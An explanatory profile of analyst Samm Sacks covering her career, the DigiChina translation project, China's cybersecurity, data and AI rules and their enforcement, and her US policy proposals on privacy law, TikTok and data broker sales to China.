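# Samm Sacks on Chinese data governance, AI policy and US-China technology competition

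## Who is Samm Sacks, and what is her analysis based on?

Samm Sacks is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. She reads China's laws, draft rules and technical standards on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) in the original Chinese, studies how officials enforce them, and draws conclusions for US policy. She has worked in the US national security community, in business and at think tanks, and has testified before Congress several times. She is a different person from David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, who takes part in many of the same debates.

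Most of the rules she studies are recent. China's Cybersecurity Law, the basis of the country's regulation of networks and data, took effect in June 2017. Two more laws followed in the autumn of 2021: the Data Security Law, which grades data by its importance to the state, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. American arguments about Chinese apps, data and AI often depend on what such laws require and whether Chinese regulators enforce them.

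### Career

Sacks has a bachelor's degree in Chinese literature from Brown University and a master's in international relations from Yale. She also did research in Beijing on a Fulbright, a US government exchange grant. *Samm Sacks*, an undated biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, also lists language training in Beijing with Princeton University and early work at the Council on Foreign Relations and in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

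Sacks then worked in national security. Her profile at DigiChina, a translation project she later helped edit, describes her as a former analyst and Chinese linguist "with the intelligence community". A 2019 biography from the U.S. House of Representatives names two employers, Booz Allen Hamilton and Defense Group Inc., where she advised senior US officials on China's science and technology. Both companies are contractors, and the two accounts probably cover the same years, which would mean she worked for the government as a contractor's employee. Neither account gives dates, but the American Academy in Berlin, where she was a lecturer in spring 2025, credited her with more than fifteen years of work on Chinese technology policy, so she probably began that work around 2010 or earlier.

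She then moved to Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, where she led analysis of China's technology sector and for a time also covered aerospace and pharmaceuticals. After that she launched an industrial cybersecurity business in Asia for Siemens, the German engineering company, focusing on the energy sector in Japan, South Korea and China. The Siemens job is unusual in a think-tank career. A foreign company that sells security products to Chinese energy firms must comply with Chinese security rules, so Sacks presumably dealt with those rules in business before she wrote about them for a policy audience.

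By late 2017 Sacks was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to *Samm Sacks*, a profile from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, she led a project there called "China Cyber Outlook", on China's evolving system for governing information technology. She also traced how Chinese drafters had referred to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, when writing their own data protection rules. By May 2019 she had moved to New America, another Washington think tank, and by April 2021 she was also a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. She held both posts into 2025.

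Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica Podcast, said in *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), recorded in Beijing in July, that Sacks had been at Yale and New America "until recently". He introduced her as a nonresident senior fellow at the Institute for America, China, and the Future of Global Affairs, part of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who advised the State Department's policy planning staff in 2021 and 2022, directs the institute.

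Sacks had already taken part in the institute's first report, which Weiss introduced in *There Are Dangers to Overestimating China* (Weiss, Nahm and colleagues, 2025). The report grew out of an October 2024 workshop on the domestic harms of American policy toward China. Weiss wanted Washington to counter espionage and other threats without damaging the openness, trade and talent that the United States also relies on. The contributors did not seek a consensus, so Weiss's framing cannot simply be taken as Sacks's own, though their views have much in common.

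Sacks is also writing a book for the University of Chicago Press. The American Academy described its subject as data and trust in an era of strategic rivalry with China, while *Samm Sacks*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), put more emphasis on data privacy and cross-border data flows. She was still working on the book in July 2026, according to Sinica Podcast. For now, readers have to piece together her argument from testimony, articles, translations and interviews.

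### DigiChina

Much of Sacks's work draws on a shared collection of translated documents. A large part of it comes from DigiChina, a project that publishes Chinese technology policy texts in English, with commentary. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster, DigiChina's editor in chief, describes how the project started. Analysts at several universities, think tanks and consultancies wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who lacked the language skills. They worked informally at first, then asked New America to host the project. Webster names Rogier Creemers of Leiden University as one of the cofounders.

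DigiChina published its first pieces in July 2017. When it announced a $250,000 grant from an AI ethics fund at Harvard and MIT in June 2018, it said twelve scholars from ten organizations had contributed. By the time of Webster's interview, it had more than 40 contributors and more than 80 translations and analyses.

A piece from December 2018 shows how Sacks contributes to this work. On November 30, China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, released draft guidelines on protecting personal information online and invited comments. Three days later DigiChina published a full English translation by Sacks and three others. In the foreword, *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules*, Sacks, Shi and Triolo (2018) explained that the draft was the ministry's first major move into this field. English readers could therefore read the rules,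 and learn that the police ministry was claiming a role in data protection, while the rules were still a draft.

Sacks did not work on DigiChina's best-known translation. On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan for developing AI up to 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), published on August 1, was the first complete English version. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, reposted it in its series *In Their Own Words* and credited the four translators, Creemers, Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania. On another page of the series, the institute's staff recommended DigiChina as "of great use to the China research community" and linked to many more of its translations.

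That is good evidence of reach, because a military institute and a group of civilian scholars were working from the same English text. It is weaker evidence of influence, since a reposted translation need not have changed anybody's mind. The translations have remained in use. In *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the law's 2025 amendments by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the translator referred readers to DigiChina for the original law.

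In June 2019, New America announced that it would run DigiChina jointly with Stanford University's new Cyber Policy Center (New America, 2019). DigiChina has published all new work at Stanford since March 2021, and its editors republished the older work there that October (New America, *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications*, 2021). The Ford Foundation became the project's main funder.

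In 2019 Sacks led a DigiChina project on data governance at New America, and she later became a senior editor. Her profile on the site still gives her that title, along with her old positions. The staff list in DigiChina's *People* has only Webster and an editor-at-large, Johanna Costigan, so Sacks's title may well be out of date.

### From Chinese documents to American policy

Webster says that much of Chinese technology policy is public for anyone who reads Chinese, though some people in Washington say it is all secret. Sacks works on the same assumption as Webster. When she testified to a Senate subcommittee on December 7, 2021, she cited a Chinese ministry's plan for the big data industry, published a week earlier. She also drew on an article from the research arm of Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, and on a law journal article by Hong Yanqing, a leading Chinese scholar of data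 law.

Her use of Hong's article shows how she gets from a Chinese text to an American policy recommendation. Hong worried that Chinese companies lose when they must build separate products for separate markets, and that a data agreement between the United States and the European Union would leave them further behind. Sacks (2021), in *Testimony of Samm Sacks*, took this as a sign of what Chinese leaders fear and urged Washington to build such a coalition. The argument is clever because it identifies a Chinese concern that the United States could use as leverage, but it relies heavily on one source. Hong's article came out of a Justice Ministry project, which brings him close to official thinking, but Chinese leaders may not share his worry.

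Sacks reads the rules and also asks which agency will apply them, with what staff, and against whom. An early example is *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, which she wrote in late 2017, while at CSIS, with Triolo and two other members of the DigiChina circle. The paper set out which government bodies were competing for authority under the new law and where drafts were still open. It also reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, had an office for security reviews, but that its staff were on loan from other agencies and had informally reviewed only a small number of foreign products. Sacks and her colleagues doubted that the office could manage reviews on the large scale that a lawyer reading only the statute might have expected.

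The method has limits, some of which are visible in the same paper. Triolo and colleagues noted that the rules for security reviews ended with a catch-all about "other risks that could harm national security", which let officials interpret their powers as broadly as they liked. Regulators could therefore become much stricter without any change to the rules, so light enforcement in one year doesn't mean it will stay light. Published documents also reveal little about what leaders decide in private, and Webster himself calls the political system "often opaque".

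Another reason for some caution is that few people do this work in English, so the same names keep appearing. Triolo wrote with Sacks in 2017 and 2018, contributed to the same SAIS report in 2025 and appeared with her on the podcast in 2026. They may both be right, but because they have shared sources and drafts for almost a decade, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between analysts who had worked independently.

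### Audiences and clients

Sacks has testified before Congress and written for magazines such as *Foreign Affairs* and *The Atlantic*. She has also contributed to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, and is a regular guest on Sinica, a podcast on current affairs in China. She lectures and often comments in newspapers and on television.

At the start of her 2021 testimony, Sacks told senators that she also advised corporate clients on China's technology policies, but she did not name them. Her profiles at DigiChina and the American Academy do not include this work, although both list her earlier jobs in business.

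Companies that operate in China need to know which rules officials enforce, and an adviser who hears about their difficulties learns things that no published document contains. But many of these companies also gain when data can cross borders and the US and Chinese economies stay connected, and Sacks often argues for policies that would allow both. This does not show that clients shaped her views, but it is a reason to check her claims about costs to business against other evidence, which is harder to do without knowing who the clients are.

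### Four terms in the debate

*Data localization* is a legal duty to keep certain data on servers inside a country. China's Cybersecurity Law requires it for some kinds of information. A company with customers in ten countries may need separate storage in several of them and be unable to combine the data in one place.

*Data sovereignty* is the broader claim that a state should control data produced within its borders or about its citizens. A government can act on this claim through localization, by requiring approval before data leaves the country, or by limiting what data foreigners may see. Sacks told the Senate that such policies were spreading well beyond China.

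*Decoupling* means the deliberate separation of two countries' technology industries, supply chains and research. The term can refer to any degree of separation. Bateman, in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that many people in Washington want a partial break, and asks whether that means cutting 15 percent of the ties or 85. Webster lists the term among the "caricatures" that tend to imply how things will turn out. Sacks calls the alternative "managed interdependence", which suggests keeping many of the ties while limiting their dangers.

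A *Track II dialogue* is an unofficial meeting between experts from two countries, often including former officials. It may accompany government talks or replace them. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can try out ideas that serving officials could not safely raise and report back on how the other side reacted.

Sacks convenes the U.S.-China Women's Tech Summit, a private series of discussions on subjects including AI, biotechnology and export controls (government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed technology abroad). According to Competition Policy International, the series is part of her effort to bring feminist perspectives on foreign policy to the study of technology and data. In April 2021, she and Anne-Marie Slaughter, the head of New America, wrote an article for Project Syndicate calling for many more women in dealings between the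 United States and China. Because the summit's sessions are private, outsiders have little way of knowing what has come of them.

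## How does she say China's data and AI rules work in practice?

In March 2020 Sacks testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee whose chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted to stop companies from sending Americans' data to China. She published a version of the testimony a month later as *Data Security and U.S.-China Tech Entanglement* (2020). In the testimony, she agreed with Hawley that the Chinese government can ultimately compel a company to hand over its data, but said this does not always happen, because companies negotiate with officials over what compliance means. Much of her other work on Chinese rules supports or refines this claim.

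### How officials get data from companies

Two articles of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law matter most here. Article 28 requires "network operators", a term that covers private and foreign companies, to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies. Sacks pointed out that the law does not define technical support. It might mean handing over encryption keys or letting the security services monitor data. Article 37 requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China, and to undergo a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

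Sacks told the senators that, in practice, an official makes a request and the company reviews it before responding. Companies sometimes use their connections in one agency to stop another from seeking certain data. Local officials also have to deliver economic growth, so they have a reason not to press companies too hard.

Her most detailed example is Didi, China's main ride-hailing company. After two passengers were murdered in 2018, Didi cited privacy in resisting police requests for data. In CSIS's *What I Learned at Alibaba's Data Protection Summit*, written that October, Sacks reported that the company refused investigators in Wenzhou twice before complying with their third request. It also handed over three boxes of data on paper, which the police could hardly use. Didi had not connected its database of users, drivers and routes to a government platform, although the rules required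 it to.

Sacks also told the senators that Tencent and Alibaba had refused to give loan data to a credit reporting program under the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Government agencies also withhold data from one another. The central bank and the state planning agency had a history of not sharing data with each other, and no single government database held everything.

These cases show that companies do resist, but they involve consumer credit and an ordinary murder investigation, not a central security agency looking for a political opponent. Sacks said that many companies routinely push back but discuss it only in private, because publicity makes officials more insistent. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check how common resistance is if companies discuss it only in private.

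### A security review, step by step

The Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which ranks information systems from 1 to 5 by their importance to national security, is one example of this negotiation. A Shanghai company with a large customer database would first assess the system itself, then work with an outside auditor, who typically has links to the local public security bureau (the police). The auditor would interview staff on site, watch the company carry out tests, and write a report for the city or provincial bureau.

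A ranking of 3 or higher brings additional duties, so the company has good reason to argue for a 2. One of these duties is "cybersecurity monitoring" connected to the police. Nobody had defined the term, so Sacks asked whether it meant "a sleepy security guard" in the building or a device installed in the network. The written scheme did not require companies to open all their data or hand over their encryption keys. The company and the regulators therefore look for an arrangement that satisfies the rules without following their strictest reading.

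When the scheme began in 2007, it covered only government systems. A 2018 draft from the Ministry of Public Security extended it to all network operators, and the core technical standard took effect in late 2019. The Data Security Law later tied companies' data security duties to the scheme, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

According to Sacks, not every review gives the police a copy of a company's data. But even without a right of access under the MLPS, the police could get the data afterwards if they can use Article 28. An auditor with links to the police is also unlikely to take the company's side in a dispute.

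She read the Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, in much the same way. The government wanted every company to use Chinese encryption algorithms, but most foreign companies did not, and regulators rarely enforced the policy because they understood the cost. Sacks was worried because the new law removed an old exception for products with encryption as only a secondary feature, such as ordinary commercial software. The law also exempted encryption in "mass consumption" products from import licenses, but the government had not yet defined the term. She told the senators that it was too early to know whether foreign companies would gain or lose. The State Council did not issue the revised regulations until 2023.

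### Privacy from companies and from the state

Sacks has also worked extensively on China's privacy rules, which many Americans did not expect China to have. In early 2018 the country's main standards body issued the Personal Information Security Specification, a detailed guide to how companies should collect, store and share personal data. Sacks judged some of the specification's requirements more onerous than those of the EU's GDPR in *New China Data Privacy Standard Looks More Far-Reaching than GDPR*, published by CSIS.

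After Hong Yanqing, the lead drafter, published a response, Sacks revised her view in CSIS's *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR*. The drafters had wanted to be easier on companies than Europe was, partly to avoid holding back AI. But the Cybersecurity Law made consent the only legal ground for collecting personal data, and Hong described working within it as "dancing with shackles". The drafters therefore added exemptions, such as one for data a company needs to carry out a contract, and dropped the word "explicit" from some consent requirements.

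Sacks accepted much of this, but warned that enforcement officials might not share the drafters' intentions. The specification was not legally binding, but it became regulators' main reference on personal data, according to DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects*.

The following year Sacks and Lorand Laskai wrote more broadly about Chinese consumers' anger over leaks and fraud in *A Movement for Personal Data Protection From Tech Giants Rises in China*, which Pacific Standard republished. In one consumer association survey, 85 percent of respondents said their data had leaked. In January 2019 an auditor linked to the industry ministry named 14 apps that had collected too much sensitive data. Less than three weeks later, four regulators announced a review of 1,000 more. Meanwhile, the government was expanding its own surveillance and showed no willingness to limit it.

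Sacks and Laskai saw no real contradiction between Beijing's desire for people to trust online services and its desire to keep control, because stricter rules for companies served the first aim without endangering the second. The two aims did conflict in places. China's e-commerce law, for instance, requires companies to delete user data but also to retain data for national security investigations.

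The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, gave much of this a firmer legal basis. Sacks discussed it with Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, in ChinaFile's *What's Behind China's Laws to Protect Privacy?*. Jia agreed that the law leaves broad room for state surveillance, but he thought a simple division between companies and the state was incomplete, because the PIPL also applies to government bodies. In one case, local prosecutors made a county agricultural bureau remove the personal details of more than 1,000 farmers from its website. Most of the early cases Jia had found against state bodies involved accidental publication like this rather than deliberate abuse.

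Jia also explains the law's origins differently from many analysts. In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), he finds that the digital economy, global influence and national security do not fully explain the law, even together. He argues that the Party also needed to respond to public anger, and that it could present itself as defending privacy against companies and local officials without mentioning its own surveillance. Sacks and Laskai had already stressed public anger in 2019, so the two accounts are closer on this point than Jia's criticism of think-tank writing might suggest.

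### Social credit

Sacks's doubts about China's social credit system come from the same research. In early 2018 she questioned whether China could pool all of a citizen's data into a single national score of trustworthiness, a plan Western media often described, since new privacy rules limited data sharing. That June she published a policy brief on the subject with Martin Chorzempa and Paul Triolo. The term "social credit" covered several separate things, including court blacklists of people who had not paid their debts, city pilot schemes and commercial credit scores. Tencent and Alibaba refused to share loan data, which showed how hard combining these systems would be.

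Sacks qualified part of that argument in February 2023, when she told a House subcommittee that separate databases "may be less of a problem" than before, because COVID-19 health apps had combined telecom, vaccination, testing and transport records across localities. China still had no single national score, but officials had combined data for a purpose they considered urgent. Jia described how officials in Henan province then misused the apps, giving red codes to people who planned to protest over frozen bank deposits, which stopped them from traveling.

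### The Data Security Law and the 2021 crackdown

The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. Sacks emphasized that it requires a balance between security and development, which an early chapter addresses. Grading data by sensitivity serves both aims, because the state can restrict the most sensitive data and let the rest circulate to support the economy. She compared the law to an inventory in an early 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *China's Data Policy and Digital Governance Future*, saying that Chinese leaders regarded data as a strategic asset but did not know which companies held what. The law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without Chinese government permission.

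In the same interview, Sacks told a story about a regulator asking a Chinese company who managed its cybersecurity. The company said it was the security guard. She used this to argue that at least part of China's data regulation deals with ordinary weaknesses, and that Americans too readily assume a sinister purpose.

The crackdown on technology companies looks less like negotiation. On July 2, 2021, two days after Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company. It was the regulator's first such review, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The CAC stopped Didi from registering new users and then ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi's shares fell more than 30 percent in four days, Lawfare reported, and new rules required security reviews before Chinese technology companies could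 list abroad. The CAC also opened reviews of three other apps, and in 2022 it fined Didi about $1.2 billion.

Didi had been Sacks's leading example of a company that could refuse the police, so its punishment was a severe test of her account. A company could apparently delay a local police bureau for weeks or months, but it had little chance of resisting a central regulator that had decided to punish it as a warning to others.

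Rivalry between agencies continued. In August 2021, Sacks, Triolo and two colleagues examined new rules that divided responsibility for critical infrastructure among the police ministry, sector regulators and the CAC. They called the arrangement a likely "bureaucratic tug-of-war" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). By the end of that year, however, Sacks told senators that Beijing was trying to break down barriers between ministries and between government and companies. In her 2023 exchange with Jia, she agreed that companies' space to push back "is shrinking".

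### Easier data exports

China first tightened its rules on sending data abroad, then loosened them. In the early years of the Cybersecurity Law, many companies kept exporting data because regulators had not fully implemented the restrictions. The two laws of 2021 seemed likely to end that gray zone, and in 2022 the CAC issued detailed rules for security assessments. Companies complained of long waits and heavy paperwork. The CAC relaxed the rules in March 2024.

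*Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024) describes how China relaxed its rules on exporting personal data. Under the 2022 rules, a company needed a security assessment to export non-sensitive personal information on 100,000 people or more, counted from the start of the previous year. The new threshold is one million people, counted from the start of the current year. A company exporting data on between 100,000 and one million people needs only a standard contract or a certification, and below 100,000 it needs neither.

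The change helps small and medium-sized companies most. About 1.09 billion people in China are online, so a large consumer business can easily pass one million. Free trade zones may write their own lists of data that can leave the country more easily. Tianjin, Shanghai, Beijing and part of Fujian had done so by August 2024, and their lists differed considerably.

The definition of "important data" remained unclear more than seven years after the term became law. One sentence of the 2024 rules requires companies to identify and declare such data themselves, but the next exempts them from applying for an assessment of important data unless the authorities have notified them or publicly designated the data as important. This ambiguity lets officials be lenient now and strict later, and Sacks and her colleagues thought it was probably deliberate because later regulations repeated it.

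### Rules for AI

Chinese rules also took effect for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, for "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered images, audio, video and text) in January 2023, and for generative AI services in August 2023. They require some providers to register their algorithms with the CAC, pass security assessments and label certain synthetic content.

In 2018 Sacks described a "tug of war" inside China between people who wanted stronger privacy protection and people who wanted AI companies to use data freely. That year's privacy standard included concessions to the second group. Her account may also help explain the generative AI rules, which changed in a similar way. A draft from April 2023 would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempts systems that companies do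 not offer to the public in China.

Companies probably have less room to negotiate over rules on political content. Sacks and Laskai noted in 2019 that Chinese officials ignore many rules but often "flex" their muscles online, citing crackdowns on platforms over content. A chatbot company may therefore be able to bargain over its training data but have very little freedom over its chatbot's answers about the Communist Party. This is an inference from her work on data and platforms, and the AI rules may develop differently.

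### If the state always prevails, does friction matter?

Sacks's critics start from the state's power to compel. *Opportunities and Challenges for Trade Policy in the Digital Economy*, from the Center for a New American Security, argues that China's 2017 laws gave the Communist Party "unchecked access to private data on Chinese networks", and that the 2021 laws went further by giving Beijing effective control over the data. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies made a related case in *Protecting Americans' Private Information from Hostile Foreign Powers*, at a September 2022 Senate hearing where Sacks also testified. The witness quoted Xi Jinping's view that whoever controls big data technologies will have "the upper hand".

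The Didi and Alibaba cases show that "unchecked" is too strong a description of everyday practice. But the critics' objection would stand even if companies successfully resisted nine requests out of ten, because the tenth could come from state security and concern a dissident or a foreign official, whom the other nine refusals would not protect. Jia's reading of the law supports the critics. He told Sacks that the PIPL does not fundamentally alter companies' duty to share information with the intelligence services, and that since the crackdown companies are probably more willing to share data with central regulators.

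Sacks acknowledged in 2020 that "If the Chinese government wants something, they can get it", and that China lacks the clear laws, oversight and means of appeal that could guarantee otherwise. But she argued that Washington still needs to understand the process to choose the right response. A single rule for American companies in China and Chinese apps in the United States would handle at least one of them badly. The American companies mostly hold Chinese citizens' data, which raises ethical questions about helping the state suppress dissent, while the Chinese apps hold Americans' data, which raises a national security question.

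That is a good argument for studying the system, but it does not show that friction protects anyone the security services seriously want to find. The stronger case for friction is that it hinders mass collection. If officials must request data from each company separately, and agencies guard what they receive, collecting information on millions of people is slower and more expensive than collecting it on one. This protection has probably weakened as Beijing has connected more databases.

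Sacks also asked Jia whether economic pressure would preserve some freedom for companies. He thought a weak economy might lead Beijing to relax enforcement, but not to make it as lax as before. The 2024 data export rules fit that forecast, but they are weak evidence about surveillance, since Beijing can let more data leave China while keeping its own access to all of it.

### Her predictions and the law today

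Sacks's early forecasts predicted the direction of Chinese regulation better than its timing. In her first 2018 article on the privacy standard, she expected a separate privacy law that year. In the follow-up, she changed this to two to five years, and China adopted the PIPL in 2021. She and Laskai wrote that Chinese consumers might soon have more protection from technology companies, on paper, than Americans did. This proved correct when the PIPL took effect, because the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law. In October 2018, she warned that companies might have less room to resist national security requests, nearly three years before the CAC acted against Didi.

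She was too optimistic about how soon the rules would settle. In early 2018 she thought the data regime would take another one to two years to finalize, but in October 2024 she was still writing about unresolved definitions. She was more cautious in her 2020 testimony, where she left open whether regulators would continue to tolerate data exports and foreign encryption.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, passed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and added an article on AI that combines support for research with ethics rules and risk monitoring. They kept companies' vague duty to assist the police and state security agencies. Companies can still negotiate over what that duty requires, but they now risk larger penalties if the negotiation fails.

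## How does she think the United States should protect its data?

Sacks wants a federal privacy law that limits what every company, Chinese or American, may collect, keep and sell. Measures aimed specifically at China would then deal with the risks that the law leaves open. A Chinese company can delay the Chinese government's requests for data, but its American users can't count on it to refuse them. Many members of Congress have concluded that Chinese apps should not hold Americans' data at all. Sacks accepts that there is a danger but thinks this remedy is too narrow.

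### Hacking and legal sale

Her argument starts from a distinction she drew in March 2020 between American companies in China and Chinese apps in the United States. Banning the apps would not address the American companies, and it would only partly protect Americans' data, because China has other ways to get it.

Sacks cited the Equifax breach, in which Chinese state hackers stole credit data on about 145 million people after the American credit bureau failed to patch a known weakness in its systems. A ban on Chinese apps would not have prevented the theft. She thought the breach reflected both carelessness and the resources of a government-backed attacker. She concluded that companies should not hold so much personal data that they become a target.

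By December 2021, when Sacks testified to a Senate Finance subcommittee, her recommendations also covered data brokers, which collect and sell personal data. "Even if TikTok were American-owned," she said, it could legally sell data to brokers, who could pass it to China's security services. She expected a privacy law to take years, so she asked for basic rules for brokers in the meantime.

She also worried that Beijing could combine data from different sources. Beijing presumably already has personnel records on about 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, roughly 400 million records from the Marriott hotel chain, and the Equifax files. With current location data from a broker, Chinese intelligence officers could look for, say, an official with a security clearance, heavy debts and regular casino visits, and try to blackmail that person.

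A privacy law would make this harder, but it would not have prevented all of it. Rules on what companies may do with consumer data would not have protected the files of the Office of Personnel Management, which is a government agency.

### A bill to support

In February 2023 Sacks endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. A House committee had approved the bill 53 to 2 the year before, but it never became law. She also shifted her emphasis from security to economics. She told a House subcommittee that spying would mainly affect people with security clearances or access to critical infrastructure, and that the commercial effects might matter more, because Chinese companies with data on foreign consumers could build better AI products and take customers from American companies in Europe and Asia.

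This argument is harder to reconcile with her remedy, because a lawmaker who accepts that foreign data gives Chinese companies an advantage could reasonably decide to keep American data away from them. In 2021 Sacks had warned against treating data like oil, because its value also depends on quality, diversity and access, and a country that hoards it may weaken itself. In 2023 she therefore proposed getting more data to American companies. One system she favored, the Global Cross Border Privacy Rules, lets companies move data between participating countries once they certify that they meet common privacy standards. She also wanted government support for techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model while the raw data stays on people's devices.

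*Economic Danger Zone* (2023), the transcript of the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, shows that her proposal was still vague on data minimization, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs. When Jan Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked about it, Sacks replied that she was not an expert on privacy law. She said that a flashlight app probably doesn't need to know where its user is, but that AI companies need plenty of good data, and that the right balance deserved more discussion. Much of the protection in a privacy law would depend on how Congress struck that balance.

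She also acknowledged that skeptics might object to presenting a domestic law as a response to China. She answered that the same basic rules would protect consumers and make foreign spying harder. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued similarly at the hearing and called any action on TikTok "only a partial solution".

### TikTok and WeChat

In August 2020 President Trump ordered bans on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and on transactions involving WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Federal judges blocked the main restrictions, and President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021. By Sacks's reasoning, the bans would have closed two routes to Americans' data and left hackers and data brokers free to use all the others. WeChat is a difficult case because many people in the United States use it to talk to relatives in China. A ban would have cut them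 off, but an American privacy law could not protect their messages once they reached a phone in China.

Congress tried again in April 2024, giving ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's US operations or face a ban (Tech Brew, 2026). The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, and the sale closed on January 22, 2026.

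A joint venture now controls TikTok's American data and content security. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with 19.9 percent, and keeps the intellectual property in the recommendation algorithm (Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*). Companies wholly owned by ByteDance still run advertising, e-commerce and the connection to TikTok abroad (EqualOcean's *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture*).

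Much of this resembles Project Texas, TikTok's earlier offer to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code. Congress had decided that offer was not enough. Fortune noted that the main difference is who owns the company.

In August 2026 the White House lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices, saying that the app was no longer a national security threat under its new ownership (PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026)). Government lawyers had issued an opinion in July allowing this, which Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed for its reading of the word "owned". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which takes a harder line on China, objected that the ownership deal gives ByteDance a way into the new American company (FDD's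 *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026)).

### What a privacy law can't reach

The case for forcing a sale of TikTok always rested partly on concern about Chinese influence over what Americans watch. If Chinese officials told ByteDance to show Americans fewer videos about Taiwan, even a strict privacy law might not apply, because no personal data would have to leave the United States or be stolen or sold.

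Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security saw a systemic risk in any platform whose owner is based in a country without the rule of law (CNAS, *How Corporations and Big Tech Leave Our Data Exposed*, 2019). Governing reported that Matt Pottinger of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the September 2022 Senate hearing that the Chinese government had made social media companies explain how their news feed algorithms work. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, said there was no evidence that TikTok had ever manipulated users or collected sensitive data for the Chinese Communist Party, but that Beijing could still coerce a Chinese company into doing so.

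Sacks knew of this problem. In 2021 she asked senators what it would mean if the Party gained effective control of information flows outside China. But her recommendations were about data, and her critics have the better argument on this point.

The sale may not have solved the problem, given what ByteDance keeps. Senator Ed Markey (2026) complained in May that the joint venture had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation. He had called the 2024 law rushed and shortsighted but considered the security risk real.

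### Selling data to China through a middleman

On February 28, 2024, President Biden ordered the Justice Department to write rules limiting bulk sales of sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", including China. Sacks had asked for rules on data brokers since 2021, but she and Peter Swire argued in *Limiting Data Broker Sales in the Name of U.S. National Security* (Swire and Sacks, 2024) that the order might be ineffective and even counterproductive. Swire is a law professor at Georgia Tech who had served on President Obama's review group on intelligence. He and Sacks both belonged to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a nonprofit that works on international data transfers.

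They expected a determined buyer to get around the limits. The order covered only some kinds of data, but ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. Location records, for example, can show that a woman visited a reproductive clinic. A buyer could also make many small purchases instead of one large one. (The final rule partly deals with this by adding up a year's transactions between the same seller and buyer.) They also doubted that the Justice Department was the right regulator, since the Federal Trade Commission usually handles commercial privacy.

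Resale is the most serious loophole. A broker in Virginia might have location records for phones on a naval base. The final rule forbids the broker from selling them to a company in Shanghai, but that company could ask a marketing firm in Singapore to buy the records and resell them. Swire and Sacks noted that such data on military personnel sells for a few cents per person.

Under the final rule, the broker may sell to the Singapore firm only if the contract forbids resale to China. Devin DeBacker, a Justice Department lawyer who worked on the rule, explained in ChinaTalk's *Data Wars and the DOJ* that if the firm breaks the contract, the broker must report it, and the department can publicly add the firm to its list of restricted buyers. The broker does not have to trace the data through every later sale. The risk of being listed should deter a firm that wants to keep buying American data,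 but a shell company set up for a single purchase has little to lose.

The order is harder to enforce against an American middleman. It rests on an emergency powers law that, as Swire and Sacks pointed out, applies only to foreign activities, so it doesn't cover the broker's sale to a company in Delaware. The Delaware company would break the rule by reselling the records to Shanghai, but the broker may have no way of knowing that it plans to. A strict privacy law could help earlier by stopping an app from collecting or selling the sailors' locations.

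### The Justice Department's rule

The department issued its final rule just after Christmas 2024. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It prohibits selling them covered data through brokerage and certain transfers of genetic data and the biological samples from which it can be derived. Companies that meet federal security requirements may still give vendors, employees and some investors linked to these countries access to covered data.

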